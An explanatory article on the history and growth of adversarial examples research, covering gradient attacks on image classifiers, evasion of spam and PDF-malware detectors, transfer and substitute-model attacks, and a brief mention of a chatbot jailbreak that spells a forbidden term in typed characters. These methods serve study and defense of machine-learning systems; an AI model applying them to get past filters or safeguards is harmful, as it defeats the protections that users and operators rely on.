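# Adversarial examples research and the roles of security and safety in its growth

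## What adversarial examples are and why people study them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The best-known examples are photographs. In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a picture of a tabby cat that a model labeled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people could hardly see, the model labeled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Research on such inputs grew from a handful of papers in 2013 to more than 16,000 by September 2026. The researchers include specialists in computer security, machine learning and the safety of advanced AI, who had different reasons for doing the work. The growth is easier to establish than how much each reason contributed to it.

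### How an attack works

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. An image classifier takes in a long list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and outputs a probability for each category, such as 88% cat and 3% dog. Its output depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers, which are set during training.

Training a model requires a measure of how wrong it is on a given input, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 88% on a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.13. If it gives "cat" 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number one might adjust, showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. To train a model, a computer calculates the slope for each parameter,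 moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

An attacker can run the same calculation on the input, keeping the parameters fixed and using the slope for each pixel to change the image in steps that raise the loss. Carlini said in the talk, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains the method with a picture of an airplane, which the attacker changes slightly in the direction that makes "cat" more probable.

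The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used it narrowly, for a correctly classified image plus a perturbation (a change to an ordinary input) that is too small for people to notice but makes the network classify the image wrongly. The OpenAI post later defined it broadly, as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both texts and recalls coining the term, defended the broad definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) but conceded that the field had no standard one. One of Goodfellow's examples was an unperturbed phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Goodfellow had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. The broad definition also covers attacks on chatbots. NIST (2025), the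 US standards agency, lists an attack on text models in which the user draws a forbidden term in typed characters and the chatbot supplies information that it withholds when the term is written in plain English.

Most research has used the narrow definition, largely because it lets a computer do the scoring. The attacker may only make a small change to a picture whose label is already known, so the label still holds. If the attacker could submit any picture, a person would have to look at each one and decide the right answer.

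### Norm bounds and robust accuracy

Researchers define a "small" perturbation by setting a norm bound, usually written ε (epsilon), which is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Its meaning depends on how they measure size. The maximum-change norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the same formula that gives the straight-line distance between two points.

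A very simple classifier for four-pixel images might add the first and third pixel values, subtract the second and fourth, and answer "cat" if the result is above zero and "dog" otherwise. For an image with the values 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45, where 0 is black and 1 is white, the result is 0.25, so the classifier answers "cat". Lowering the first and third pixels by 0.10 and raising the other two by 0.10 changes the result to −0.15 and the answer to "dog". This perturbation measures 0.10 by the maximum-change norm and 0.20 by the Euclidean norm (the square root of 4 × 0.10²).

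An attacker could instead lower only the first pixel, by 0.20. The Euclidean size of the change is the same, but the maximum change is twice as large. The result falls only to 0.05, which still gives "cat". A Euclidean bound of 0.20 allows both attacks, while a maximum-change bound of 0.10 allows only the one that spreads the change across pixels. Goodfellow prefers the maximum-change norm for images partly because it stops an attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels and erasing, say, one stroke of a handwritten digit, which would change the right answer.

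Four pixels make the trick look harder than it is. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out, a model of this simple additive kind responds to the sum of all the small changes, so the effect grows with the number of pixels while the largest single change stays the same. With n pixels, an average weight of size m and a bound of ε, the result can shift by ε × m × n. In a picture of 10,000 pixels with weights of size 1, moving every pixel by one step on the usual 256-level scale shifts the result by about 39. Their recipe for an attack follows directly:

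perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

The method changes each pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It is an approximation for deep networks because they are not simple sums, but it worked well enough to make a network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon with an ε of 0.007.

Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly when they instead used much smaller perturbations computed to fool that network.

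Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated bound. It can be much lower than ordinary accuracy, as results from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, show. On a standard set of small color photographs, with a maximum change of 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range), an ordinarily trained model scores 94.78% on untouched images and 0.0% under attack. The top-ranked model scores 93.68% on untouched images and 73.71% under attack.

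Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require finding the worst perturbation that the bound allows, which is generally intractable for neural networks. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have, so the published figure depends on the strength of those attacks and can overstate robustness but not understate it. One defense in the ranking kept 18.50% accuracy against the standard set of attacks but only 7.40% against a later, stronger attack.

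### Threat models

A norm bound is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, an attacker might want the model to give any wrong label, know everything about the model, and be able to change each pixel by at most 8/255. The limits on what an attacker can do vary by field. Someone disguising a malicious program does not care how many bytes change, as long as the program still runs and does its damage.

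Attacks are usually divided by the attacker's goal into targeted and untargeted. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, illustrate the difference with a cat. A targeted attacker succeeds only if the model gives the cat a specific wrong label, such as "dog", while an untargeted attacker succeeds with any label other than "cat". The difference matters in practice because a burglar trying to get past a face-recognition lock must be mistaken for an authorized user, not just for a random stranger.

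A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but can train a substitute model on the target's answers, compute adversarial examples against the substitute, and send those to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Security researchers also study white-box attacks because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the assumption cryptographers have worked on since the nineteenth century that the enemy will learn how a system works.

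Researchers in computer security already used the term "evasion attack" for fooling a trained model at the time of use. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that newcomers rediscovered phenomena that this older field had already explored. The term "targeted" can also be confusing. In the older usage, which Biggio and Roli keep, a targeted attack is one on a particular user or set of inputs, and an attack that aims for a particular wrong answer is "error-specific".

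### Security, safety and science

The security motive is to protect deployed systems from attackers. A paper with this motive might say that spammers can reword a message to get it past a filter, and then present a method that stops them. Real papers often say something close to this. For example, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) says that adversarial examples "pose security concerns" because an adversary could use them even without access to the underlying model.

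People with a safety motive want to prevent serious harm from increasingly capable AI, whether or not anyone attacks it. They might argue that if a slight change of input can overturn a model's behavior, we cannot trust a much more capable model to do what its designers intended. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI took this position in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It described the vulnerability as a serious problem for existing alignment proposals (plans for making AI systems act as their designers intend) and said that people in AI safety had often assumed the problem would go away by itself.

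Adversarial attacks are worth studying even when attackers are not the concern, because they can reveal rare failures that random testing would probably miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A strong adversary searches for the failure deliberately, and if it cannot produce one, the system is unlikely to fail by chance.

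Some researchers study adversarial examples for scientific reasons, to understand or improve how models learn and generalize. They might ask what networks have learned if they match people on ordinary photographs but fail on ones that no person would misread. Szegedy and colleagues wrote in this spirit about "blind spots" and counter-intuitive properties, and Gilmer and colleagues note that the early work on small perturbations had no security motivation. By 2018, Goodfellow could also point to a practical benefit unrelated to attackers, since a method that grew out of adversarial examples had come first in a thorough comparison of ways to learn from partly labeled data.

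Papers are hard to sort into these three groups because many researchers have more than one motive. OpenAI's post called adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on" on the grounds that they are a concrete problem in AI safety. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017), presented training on adversarial examples as a way both to resist attack and to lower error on ordinary inputs. Terminology doesn't reliably show motive either. Nearly everyone in the field writes about attacks, defenses and adversaries, and Carlini and colleagues explained in a footnote that they used "defense" even for work with no security purpose. "Safety" often refers to the safety of cars or medical devices rather than advanced AI.

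Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, read 91 papers on attacks and defenses from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which that year required authors to describe the wider impact of their work. Of the 88 papers with such a statement, 62 treated robustness as good in itself. Of all 91 papers, 32 had military funding, 60 had other government funding, 28 had industry funding and 9 had support from nonprofits or other sources, with many drawing on several of these. Albert and colleagues concluded that most of the researchers saw their goal as securing systems. That may be right, but someone with a safety or scientific motive could also call robustness good in itself, and 58 of the 88 statements mostly repeated the paper's own conclusions, which is unsurprising given that they were required. A paper that presents a security threat and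 has defense funding can still be most useful to people studying how networks see.

### The claim and the evidence for it

The claim at issue is that security, not concern about the safety of advanced AI, drove the growth of this research. This could mean that security was the most common motive among the people who did the work, or that the literature would have been much smaller without it. The second reading is a claim about counterfactual credit, which is the difference a person, group or funder made compared with what would have happened without them. The first reading could be true and the second false if most of the people who cited security would have written much the same papers out of scientific interest. The claim also leaves out scientific interest as a third motive, so evidence that safety played a small part in the early growth does not by itself show that security drove it.

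Five kinds of evidence bear on the roles of security and safety in the field's growth. One is its origins, including who began the work and why. Origins alone do not settle much, because Biggio and Roli trace the subject to studies of spam filters in 2004, while many machine-learning researchers start with the image classifiers of 2013. Another is the field's methods. If its working rules came from computer security, that is a real influence, but researchers can borrow methods without sharing the motives behind them. Carlini and colleagues argue that even a purely scientific defense paper needs a threat model, since without one nobody could show its claim to be false.

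Researchers' careers are some evidence of what they cared about, but careers cross between security and safety. Carlini's talk, for example, was a security researcher's warning to alignment researchers. Funding shows what funders wanted to support, but not whether the work would have gone ahead without them. Timing can rule out some explanations, because funding that arrived after the field had grown large cannot have caused the earlier growth. Timing is much less useful for choosing between causes that rose together, and in these years the use of machine learning, the number of people researching it and the worry about its misuse all rose.

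## How fast the field grew

By September 2026, researchers had posted about 16,500 papers on adversarial examples to arXiv, the website where most machine-learning researchers share their work before or instead of publishing it in a journal. That total combines two lists compiled in different ways. Two rougher counts, from 2017 and 2019, cover the earlier years.

The earliest count cited here is in a footnote to *Wild Patterns*, which first appeared in December 2017. Biggio and Roli put the number of arXiv papers on the subject at more than 150 in the previous two years. Carlini later began a list of every such paper. Carlini's reading list for newcomers (2018), last updated on 26 November 2019, linked to it as an unfiltered list of "1000+" papers.

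Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced that a research group there would continue it. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers, bringing the total to 16,503.

### What the lists include

Carlini included a paper if it was mainly about adversarial examples or made extensive use of them. Lorenz (2024), who keeps a parallel list based on Carlini's, applies the same rule and warns that the list may miss some papers because there are so many. Because extensive use is enough, some papers with another main subject qualify, such as those on tools that alter people's photographs to defeat face recognition.

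A bigger problem for measuring growth is that the lists cover only arXiv, so they miss papers published elsewhere and never posted there. This probably matters most for the older security research, and leaving out early work makes the later growth look steeper than it was. According to Biggio and Roli, the older research had a workshop at NeurIPS in 2007, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and an annual workshop, AISec, that reached its tenth edition in 2017.

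The Waseda group replaced Carlini's judgment with a text classifier. The classifier gives each word in a paper a weight, which is higher if the word is common in that paper and rare in others. It then combines the weights into a score from 0 to 100% for how closely the paper resembles those on Carlini's list. The continuation includes every paper that scores at least 40%.

On papers held back from training, the classifier achieved an AUC of 0.998, which means it scores a random paper from Carlini's list higher than a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. It can still accept many wrong papers, because unrelated papers on arXiv vastly outnumber relevant ones. If it screened 100,000 unrelated papers and wrongly accepted 0.5% of them, it would add 500 false entries.

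The 40% cut-off is also generous. Of the 226 papers listed for August 2026, 40 score 90% or more, while 55 score below 50%. One low-scoring paper is about improving image generators, where "adversarial" has a different meaning. Others study how to plant a hidden trigger in a model during training, or how to find out whose data a model was trained on. These are attacks on machine learning, but they aren't adversarial examples. Many low-scoring papers are about tricking chatbots and AI agents with text, which counts as an adversarial example only under the broad definition.

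A stricter cut-off would not simply fix this. A January 2026 paper on scaling up certified robustness, which is clearly on the subject, scores only 42%, while a July paper on undetectable hidden triggers scores 99%. The classifier could also miss relevant papers that use newer vocabulary, because it learned from a list that ended in 2025. On balance, the continuation probably counts too many papers under the narrow definition.

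### Growth rates and the steepest years

Carlini's list went from about 1,000 papers to 13,697 in 5.8 years. The average annual growth rate is therefore

(13,697 ÷ 1,000)^(1/5.8) − 1 ≈ 0.57, or 57% a year.

This is an upper estimate because "1000+" is a minimum. If the list already held 1,500 papers in November 2019, the rate would be 46%.

An average of 57% does not mean that the list grew by 57% every year. Another year at that rate would have added about 7,800 papers, but the continuation found only 2,806 in eleven and a half months, which raised the total by about 20%. The fastest growth must have come earlier. The number of new papers per month gives a better idea of when:

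| Period | Papers added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | more than 150 | more than 6 |
| December 2017 – November 2019 | about 850 | about 36 |
| November 2019 – September 2025 | about 12,700 | about 180 |
| September 2025 – August 2026 | 2,806 | about 244 |

The second row comes from subtracting Biggio and Roli's 150 from Carlini's 1,000. The result is rough because both numbers are lower bounds and may have been counted differently. Still, monthly output rose nearly sixfold between the first two periods, more than differences in counting could easily explain. It then rose about fivefold between the second period and the third, but the third lasted almost six years, and its average doesn't show how output changed during that time.

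The increase in the last row is much less certain. Monthly output in the continuation is about a third higher than the average for the preceding six years, but a quarter of the August papers score below 50%. If the other months have the same mix, dropping those papers would lower the average to about 185 a month, almost the same as the earlier figure. Single months are also a poor guide, because the full months in the continuation range from 204 papers in January 2026 to 341 in May. August's 226 is slightly below average.

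A study that did not use Carlini's list found that the field took off at about the same time. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers mainly by which other papers they cite. They searched the map for groups containing certain keywords, then read titles and abstracts to exclude irrelevant groups.

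The largest group of papers Toner and Acharya found on robustness, meaning how well AI systems avoid failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, had 4,406 papers and was almost entirely about creating adversarial examples and defending against them. In a random sample from this group, 96% of papers were relevant, give or take 10 percentage points. Toner and Acharya also found two smaller groups, of 967 and 781 papers, that mixed adversarial examples with other robustness topics. The three groups together contained almost no papers from before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and began growing quickly around 2017, and output from both the United States and China rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020.

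Their main group is also surprisingly large, given that they used the version of the map that preceded a major update in August 2021. If Carlini's list had grown at a steady 57% a year from 1,000 papers in November 2019, it would have held only about 2,100 by then, less than half as many as their main group. Part of the gap may come from papers that never appeared on arXiv. Carlini's list may also have grown much faster than 57% a year at first and more slowly later, as the monthly figures suggest.

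The field grew fastest relative to its size between about 2017 and 2020. It has added far more papers per year since then, but to a much larger base.

### Comparison with machine learning as a whole

Machine learning was growing quickly in the same years, so the number of papers on almost any topic within it would have risen. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* analyzed every paper accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. These conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase of about 29% a year. Their acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so the rise came mostly from researchers submitting more papers.

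This 29% is growth in yearly output, whereas the 57% for Carlini's list is growth in a running total, so the two rates are not evidence that adversarial examples research grew twice as fast. A running total that starts small can grow very quickly even if researchers publish the same number of papers every year.

Yearly output gives a fairer comparison. Researchers posted about 430 papers a year on adversarial examples in 2018 and 2019, and about 2,900 a year in the period covered by the continuation. The midpoints of those periods are a little over seven years apart, so output grew about 30% a year. If the field had only kept pace with the conferences, its output would have reached about 2,700 papers a year.

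Since about 2019, the general growth of machine learning is enough to account for nearly all of the increase in adversarial examples papers. The comparison may even overstate how fast the field grew. If Carlini's list already held 1,500 papers in November 2019, the number published each year grew by only about 22% a year, more slowly than the conferences. Both measures are imperfect, since conferences accept only a minority of submissions and arXiv takes in far more. But the figures show no sign that research on adversarial examples kept growing faster than the rest of machine learning after the first surge.

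Output on adversarial examples rose nearly sixfold between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. The conference figures begin in 2019, and their fastest two-year rise was 85%, from 2023 to 2025. Unless machine learning as a whole grew several times faster before 2019 than after it, most of the early surge was specific to adversarial examples.

The field has always been a small part of machine learning. In 2020, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 3,669 papers. The 91 NeurIPS papers on attacks and defenses that Albert and colleagues read from that year made up 2.5% of the total. The field's share was higher than that because ICML and ICLR also accepted papers on the subject.

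### Adversarial examples within AI safety research

Several teams have tried to measure AI safety research, and the share made up by adversarial examples varies widely depending on what they count. Toner and Acharya defined AI safety as technical research to identify and avoid unintended behavior, and looked at three parts of it. They found 6,154 papers in groups on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), and 4,039 on reward learning, which tries to have a system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective. The main group of papers on adversarial examples made up 29% of the total, which was more than reward learning but less than interpretability.

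That share depends heavily on the choice of three areas. Toner and Acharya warned that they had made many subjective judgments and that their groups were not a comprehensive sample of safety research. For example, distributional shift is a common robustness problem in which a model receives data unlike its training data, but they left the term out of their keywords because researchers use it across much of machine learning.

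Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research on new technologies, uses a wider definition. Its *How we define AI safety* explains that the Observatory had to write its own definition because no accepted one exists. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports that, by the Observatory's count, about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, ethics, robustness or governance. The yearly number of these papers rose 315% over that period, from around 1,800 to more than 7,000, which is growth of about 33% a year.

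The Emerging Technology Observatory's published totals for AI safety research do not separate out robustness, but they allow a rough comparison of size. *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Carlini's list is about a quarter of that length. This fraction is not the share of safety articles that are about adversarial examples, because the two sources cover different years and some papers on Carlini's list would not meet the Observatory's definition of AI safety.

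The conference analysis used a much narrower definition. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers and classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, defined as work on frontier models (the most capable ones) and misalignment. Of those, 298 (13%) were on adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

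But the same analysis found only 26 AI safety papers of any kind at the three conferences in 2020, so its definition of safety must have excluded at least 65 of the 91 NeurIPS 2020 papers that Albert and colleagues read.

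## Two origins: spam filters and image classifiers

Two groups of researchers discovered adversarial examples, largely independently. Computer security researchers began studying them in the early 2000s, because spammers were already using them to get past email filters. Deep learning researchers, who train neural networks with many layers, came across them in 2013 while studying what their networks had learned. The surge in papers came after the second discovery.

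### Spam filters

The most popular statistical spam filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. In a simple version, the weight is the natural logarithm of the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate email, so words more common in spam get positive weights and words more common in legitimate email get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Because its answer depends on a weighted sum, it is a linear classifier, like the four-pixel classifier described earlier.

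A made-up filter with five words shows how a spammer can beat it:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate email containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.5% | 3.0 |
| free | 20% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Thursday | 1% | 4% | −1.4 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | −1.6 |
| meeting | 1% | 6% | −1.8 |

Suppose the filter blocks any message with a total above 0. An advertisement containing "free" and "pills" scores 4.6, so the filter blocks it. The spammer can keep the sales pitch and add "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday" at the bottom. The total falls to 2.8, then 1.2, then −0.2, and the message gets through, although anyone who opens it still sees an advertisement for pills.

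*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter's weights. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get a message through, and makes them if they cost less than the delivered message would earn.

They tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

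Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to counter the attack. When a message looks innocent, this filter computes which spam messages a spammer would have disguised in exactly that form, and takes into account how likely they are. It missed only 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack. But the method requires knowledge of the spammer's costs, and the spammer must not realize that the filter has changed. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging back and forth. Words that the spammer overused stopped counting as innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and they then counted as innocent again.

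Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. But a spammer can open an account behind the filter, send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek proved that this is enough to beat a linear filter that only checks which words are present. If all word changes count equally, the attacker can always find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows polynomially with the number of features, not exponentially.

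They tried the method on filters they had trained on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail users. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none needed over 50% more. But the method required many test messages. Against naive Bayes, the median was 261,000 when the attacker chose from 23,000 dictionary words and 25,000 with a list of 1,000 common words.

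A companion paper by Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for attacks that were more practical. It compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two kinds of email as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam when both filters wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate email. The table shows how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets:

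| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public collections of text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Takes the first helpful words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Attackers who had to guess which words to add did best with words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. When attackers could send test messages, the more accurate filter was easier to fool than naive Bayes because some of its weights were much larger. The single strongest sign of legitimate mail in that filter supplied 63% of the score change a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

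Retraining on disguised messages restored both filters to about their original accuracy, and Lowd and Meek recommended doing it often. Their motive was security. They conceded that solving a spammer's problems might seem counterproductive, but argued that people had to find filters' weaknesses before they could fix them.

### A taxonomy of attacks

Researchers had also begun to use machine learning in intrusion detectors, which watch a network for break-ins. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used such a detector as their main example but asked more generally how someone can attack a system that learns.

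They classified attacks by influence, specificity and security violation. Influence separates causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe the system or analyze it from outside. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants to get one particular intrusion through, to indiscriminate attacks, where any intrusion is enough. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get something harmful past the system, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless.

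Adding innocent words to a spam message is an exploratory integrity attack. Flooding a filter's training data with spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter starts blocking normal email, is a causative availability attack. Adversarial images are also exploratory integrity attacks, so security researchers had a category for them seven years before deep learning researchers described them. Biggio and Roli were still building on this taxonomy in 2017.

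Barreno and colleagues offered less on defense and called their suggestions speculative. One was to move the boundary between "normal" and "intrusion" at random, which would make a targeted attack harder but also raise the detector's ordinary error rate. Another was to mislead the attacker about what the detector had learned. They followed standard security practice in assuming that the attacker would know which learning algorithm the system used.

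### Gradient attacks on malware detectors

Most of this early work attacked linear classifiers, and some security researchers came to think that nonlinear ones might be much safer. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 study in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files. When the detector used a nonlinear classifier, their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov suggested that the classifier was robust because an attacker could not easily reverse its complicated transformation of the input.

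The attack was suited to linear classifiers, so this result did not show how well the detector would withstand an attack made for it. Biggio and Roli recall wondering what such an attack would look like and realizing that it could use the gradient. An attacker only needs to know which small change lowers the classifier's score fastest, and can find this from the gradient without working backward through the whole transformation.

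With Šrndić and Laskov among their co-authors, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) presented this method in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, at a conference in Prague in September 2013. Their classifier gives an input x a score g(x), which is positive if the input looks malicious and negative if it looks harmless. Starting from a malicious input x₀, the attacker tries to

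minimize g(x) while keeping the distance from x to x₀ at or below d_max.

The attacker computes the gradient of g and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step leaves the allowed region, the attacker moves the input back to the region's edge. The attacker repeats this until the score stops falling, and seeks the lowest possible score rather than one just below zero because a defender could block a borderline input by adjusting the threshold slightly.

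The search can reach regions with no training data, where the classifier's score means little. To avoid this, Biggio and colleagues added an optional mimicry term that pulls the altered input toward known harmless examples.

They first demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits, using a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They trained it on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack made it label a 3 as a 7. The altered image looked little like a 7 unless the attack used mimicry, which produced a mixture of the two digits. They did not try to hide the changes from people.

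The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. PDF files contain keywords that mark features such as pages, comments and scripts, and the detectors classified each file by how often each of about 100 keywords appeared. Removing parts of a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords.

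The attack almost always evaded a linear support vector machine with 5 to 10 additions. In most cases it began by adding the same keyword over and over, because a linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. A support vector machine with curved boundaries was harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust still. But the neural networks seemed robust partly because the attack relied on the gradient, which was close to zero over the large regions where their scores were nearly flat. Mimicry gave the attack a direction to follow in those regions, and it then succeeded far more often.

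The attacker did not need to know the detector's parameters. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on only 100 files, labeled by the target detector, and computed the attack against the substitute. The attack was only slightly less successful than one computed with full knowledge of the target.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this work as the first to show that learning algorithms were vulnerable to "optimization-based evasion attacks". That claim is too broad, since Dalvi and colleagues had already solved an optimization problem to find the easiest way to disguise spam. The 2013 paper introduced a method that worked on nonlinear classifiers in general, including neural networks, as long as their scores changed smoothly. Biggio and Roli also say that the paper reported the first adversarial examples on handwritten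 digits against nonlinear classifiers, but its digit experiment used a linear classifier, and only its PDF experiment used nonlinear ones.

### The discovery in neural networks

Szegedy and colleagues started instead by asking how neural networks represent what they have learned. Other researchers had interpreted individual units in a network by finding the images that made each unit respond most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues found in the first part of their paper that random combinations of units gave equally meaningful groups of images, which suggests that single units have no special role.

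They then tested a common assumption in computer vision, that a network which recognizes an image will also recognize any image almost identical to it. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimize the Euclidean size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1.

This has the same form as the spammer's search for the cheapest disguise. It is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they instead minimized

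c × (size of r) + (loss on x + r for the label l).

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label a high probability. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts, and they searched over values of c to find a small change that produced the wrong label. Each search used L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that computes the gradient repeatedly and uses recent gradients to choose better steps.

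The method found an adversarial example for every sample the researchers tried, on every network they studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, which labeled every photograph in an altered set "ostrich". For 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065. Distortion is the square root of the average squared change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.0065 is less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels.

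Szegedy and colleagues had expected the changes that fooled one network to be accidents of its particular training. To check, they computed adversarial examples for one model and tested them on others. The table shows some of their results for handwritten digits, as the percentage of altered images that each model got wrong:

| Changes computed for | Linear classifier | Network with 100 units per layer | Network with 200 units per layer | Autoencoder-based classifier |
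|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Network with 100 units per layer | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Network with 200 units per layer | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder-based classifier | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random noise | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The two networks each have two hidden layers. The autoencoder-based classifier builds on a network that first learned to reproduce its input. The noise had a distortion of 0.1, more than any of the computed changes, so degrading the image does not alone explain the errors in the other rows. Transfer between these models was still far from reliable. Even the highest error rate from transfer, 38.2%, was for the linear classifier, which already got 6.7% of the unaltered images wrong.

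Adversarial examples transferred much better when the changes were larger. Two networks of the same design each trained on a different half of the training images. Adversarial examples made for the first network caused an error rate of only 5.9% on the second. Scaling up the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%. The smallest change that fools one network only just crosses that network's decision boundary, so it's not surprising that it often fails to cross another's.

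This result showed that adversarial examples were not just a quirk of one network or one training set. But Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for them. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. This explanation was simpler than the extreme nonlinearity that many people had blamed.

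Their argument starts from the effect described earlier. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, raising the pixels with positive weights by ε and lowering the others by ε shifts the score by ε × m × n. A handwritten digit in the standard data set has 784 pixels, so with an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.25, the shift is 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. A standard two-way classifier would turn a score of 10 into a confidence of 99.995%. Reversing the changes could lower that score to −9.6, giving almost the same confidence in the opposite answer.

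If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. With weights of equal size, the shift is 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7, or 28 times smaller. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, it is about 390 times smaller. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite visible noise, yet misclassify it after a change too small to see.

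The spam attack relied on the same arithmetic but a different limit. A spammer wants to add few words, so the most useful ones are those with the largest weights. An image attack can change every pixel, but only slightly, and the effects of even small weights add up across the image.

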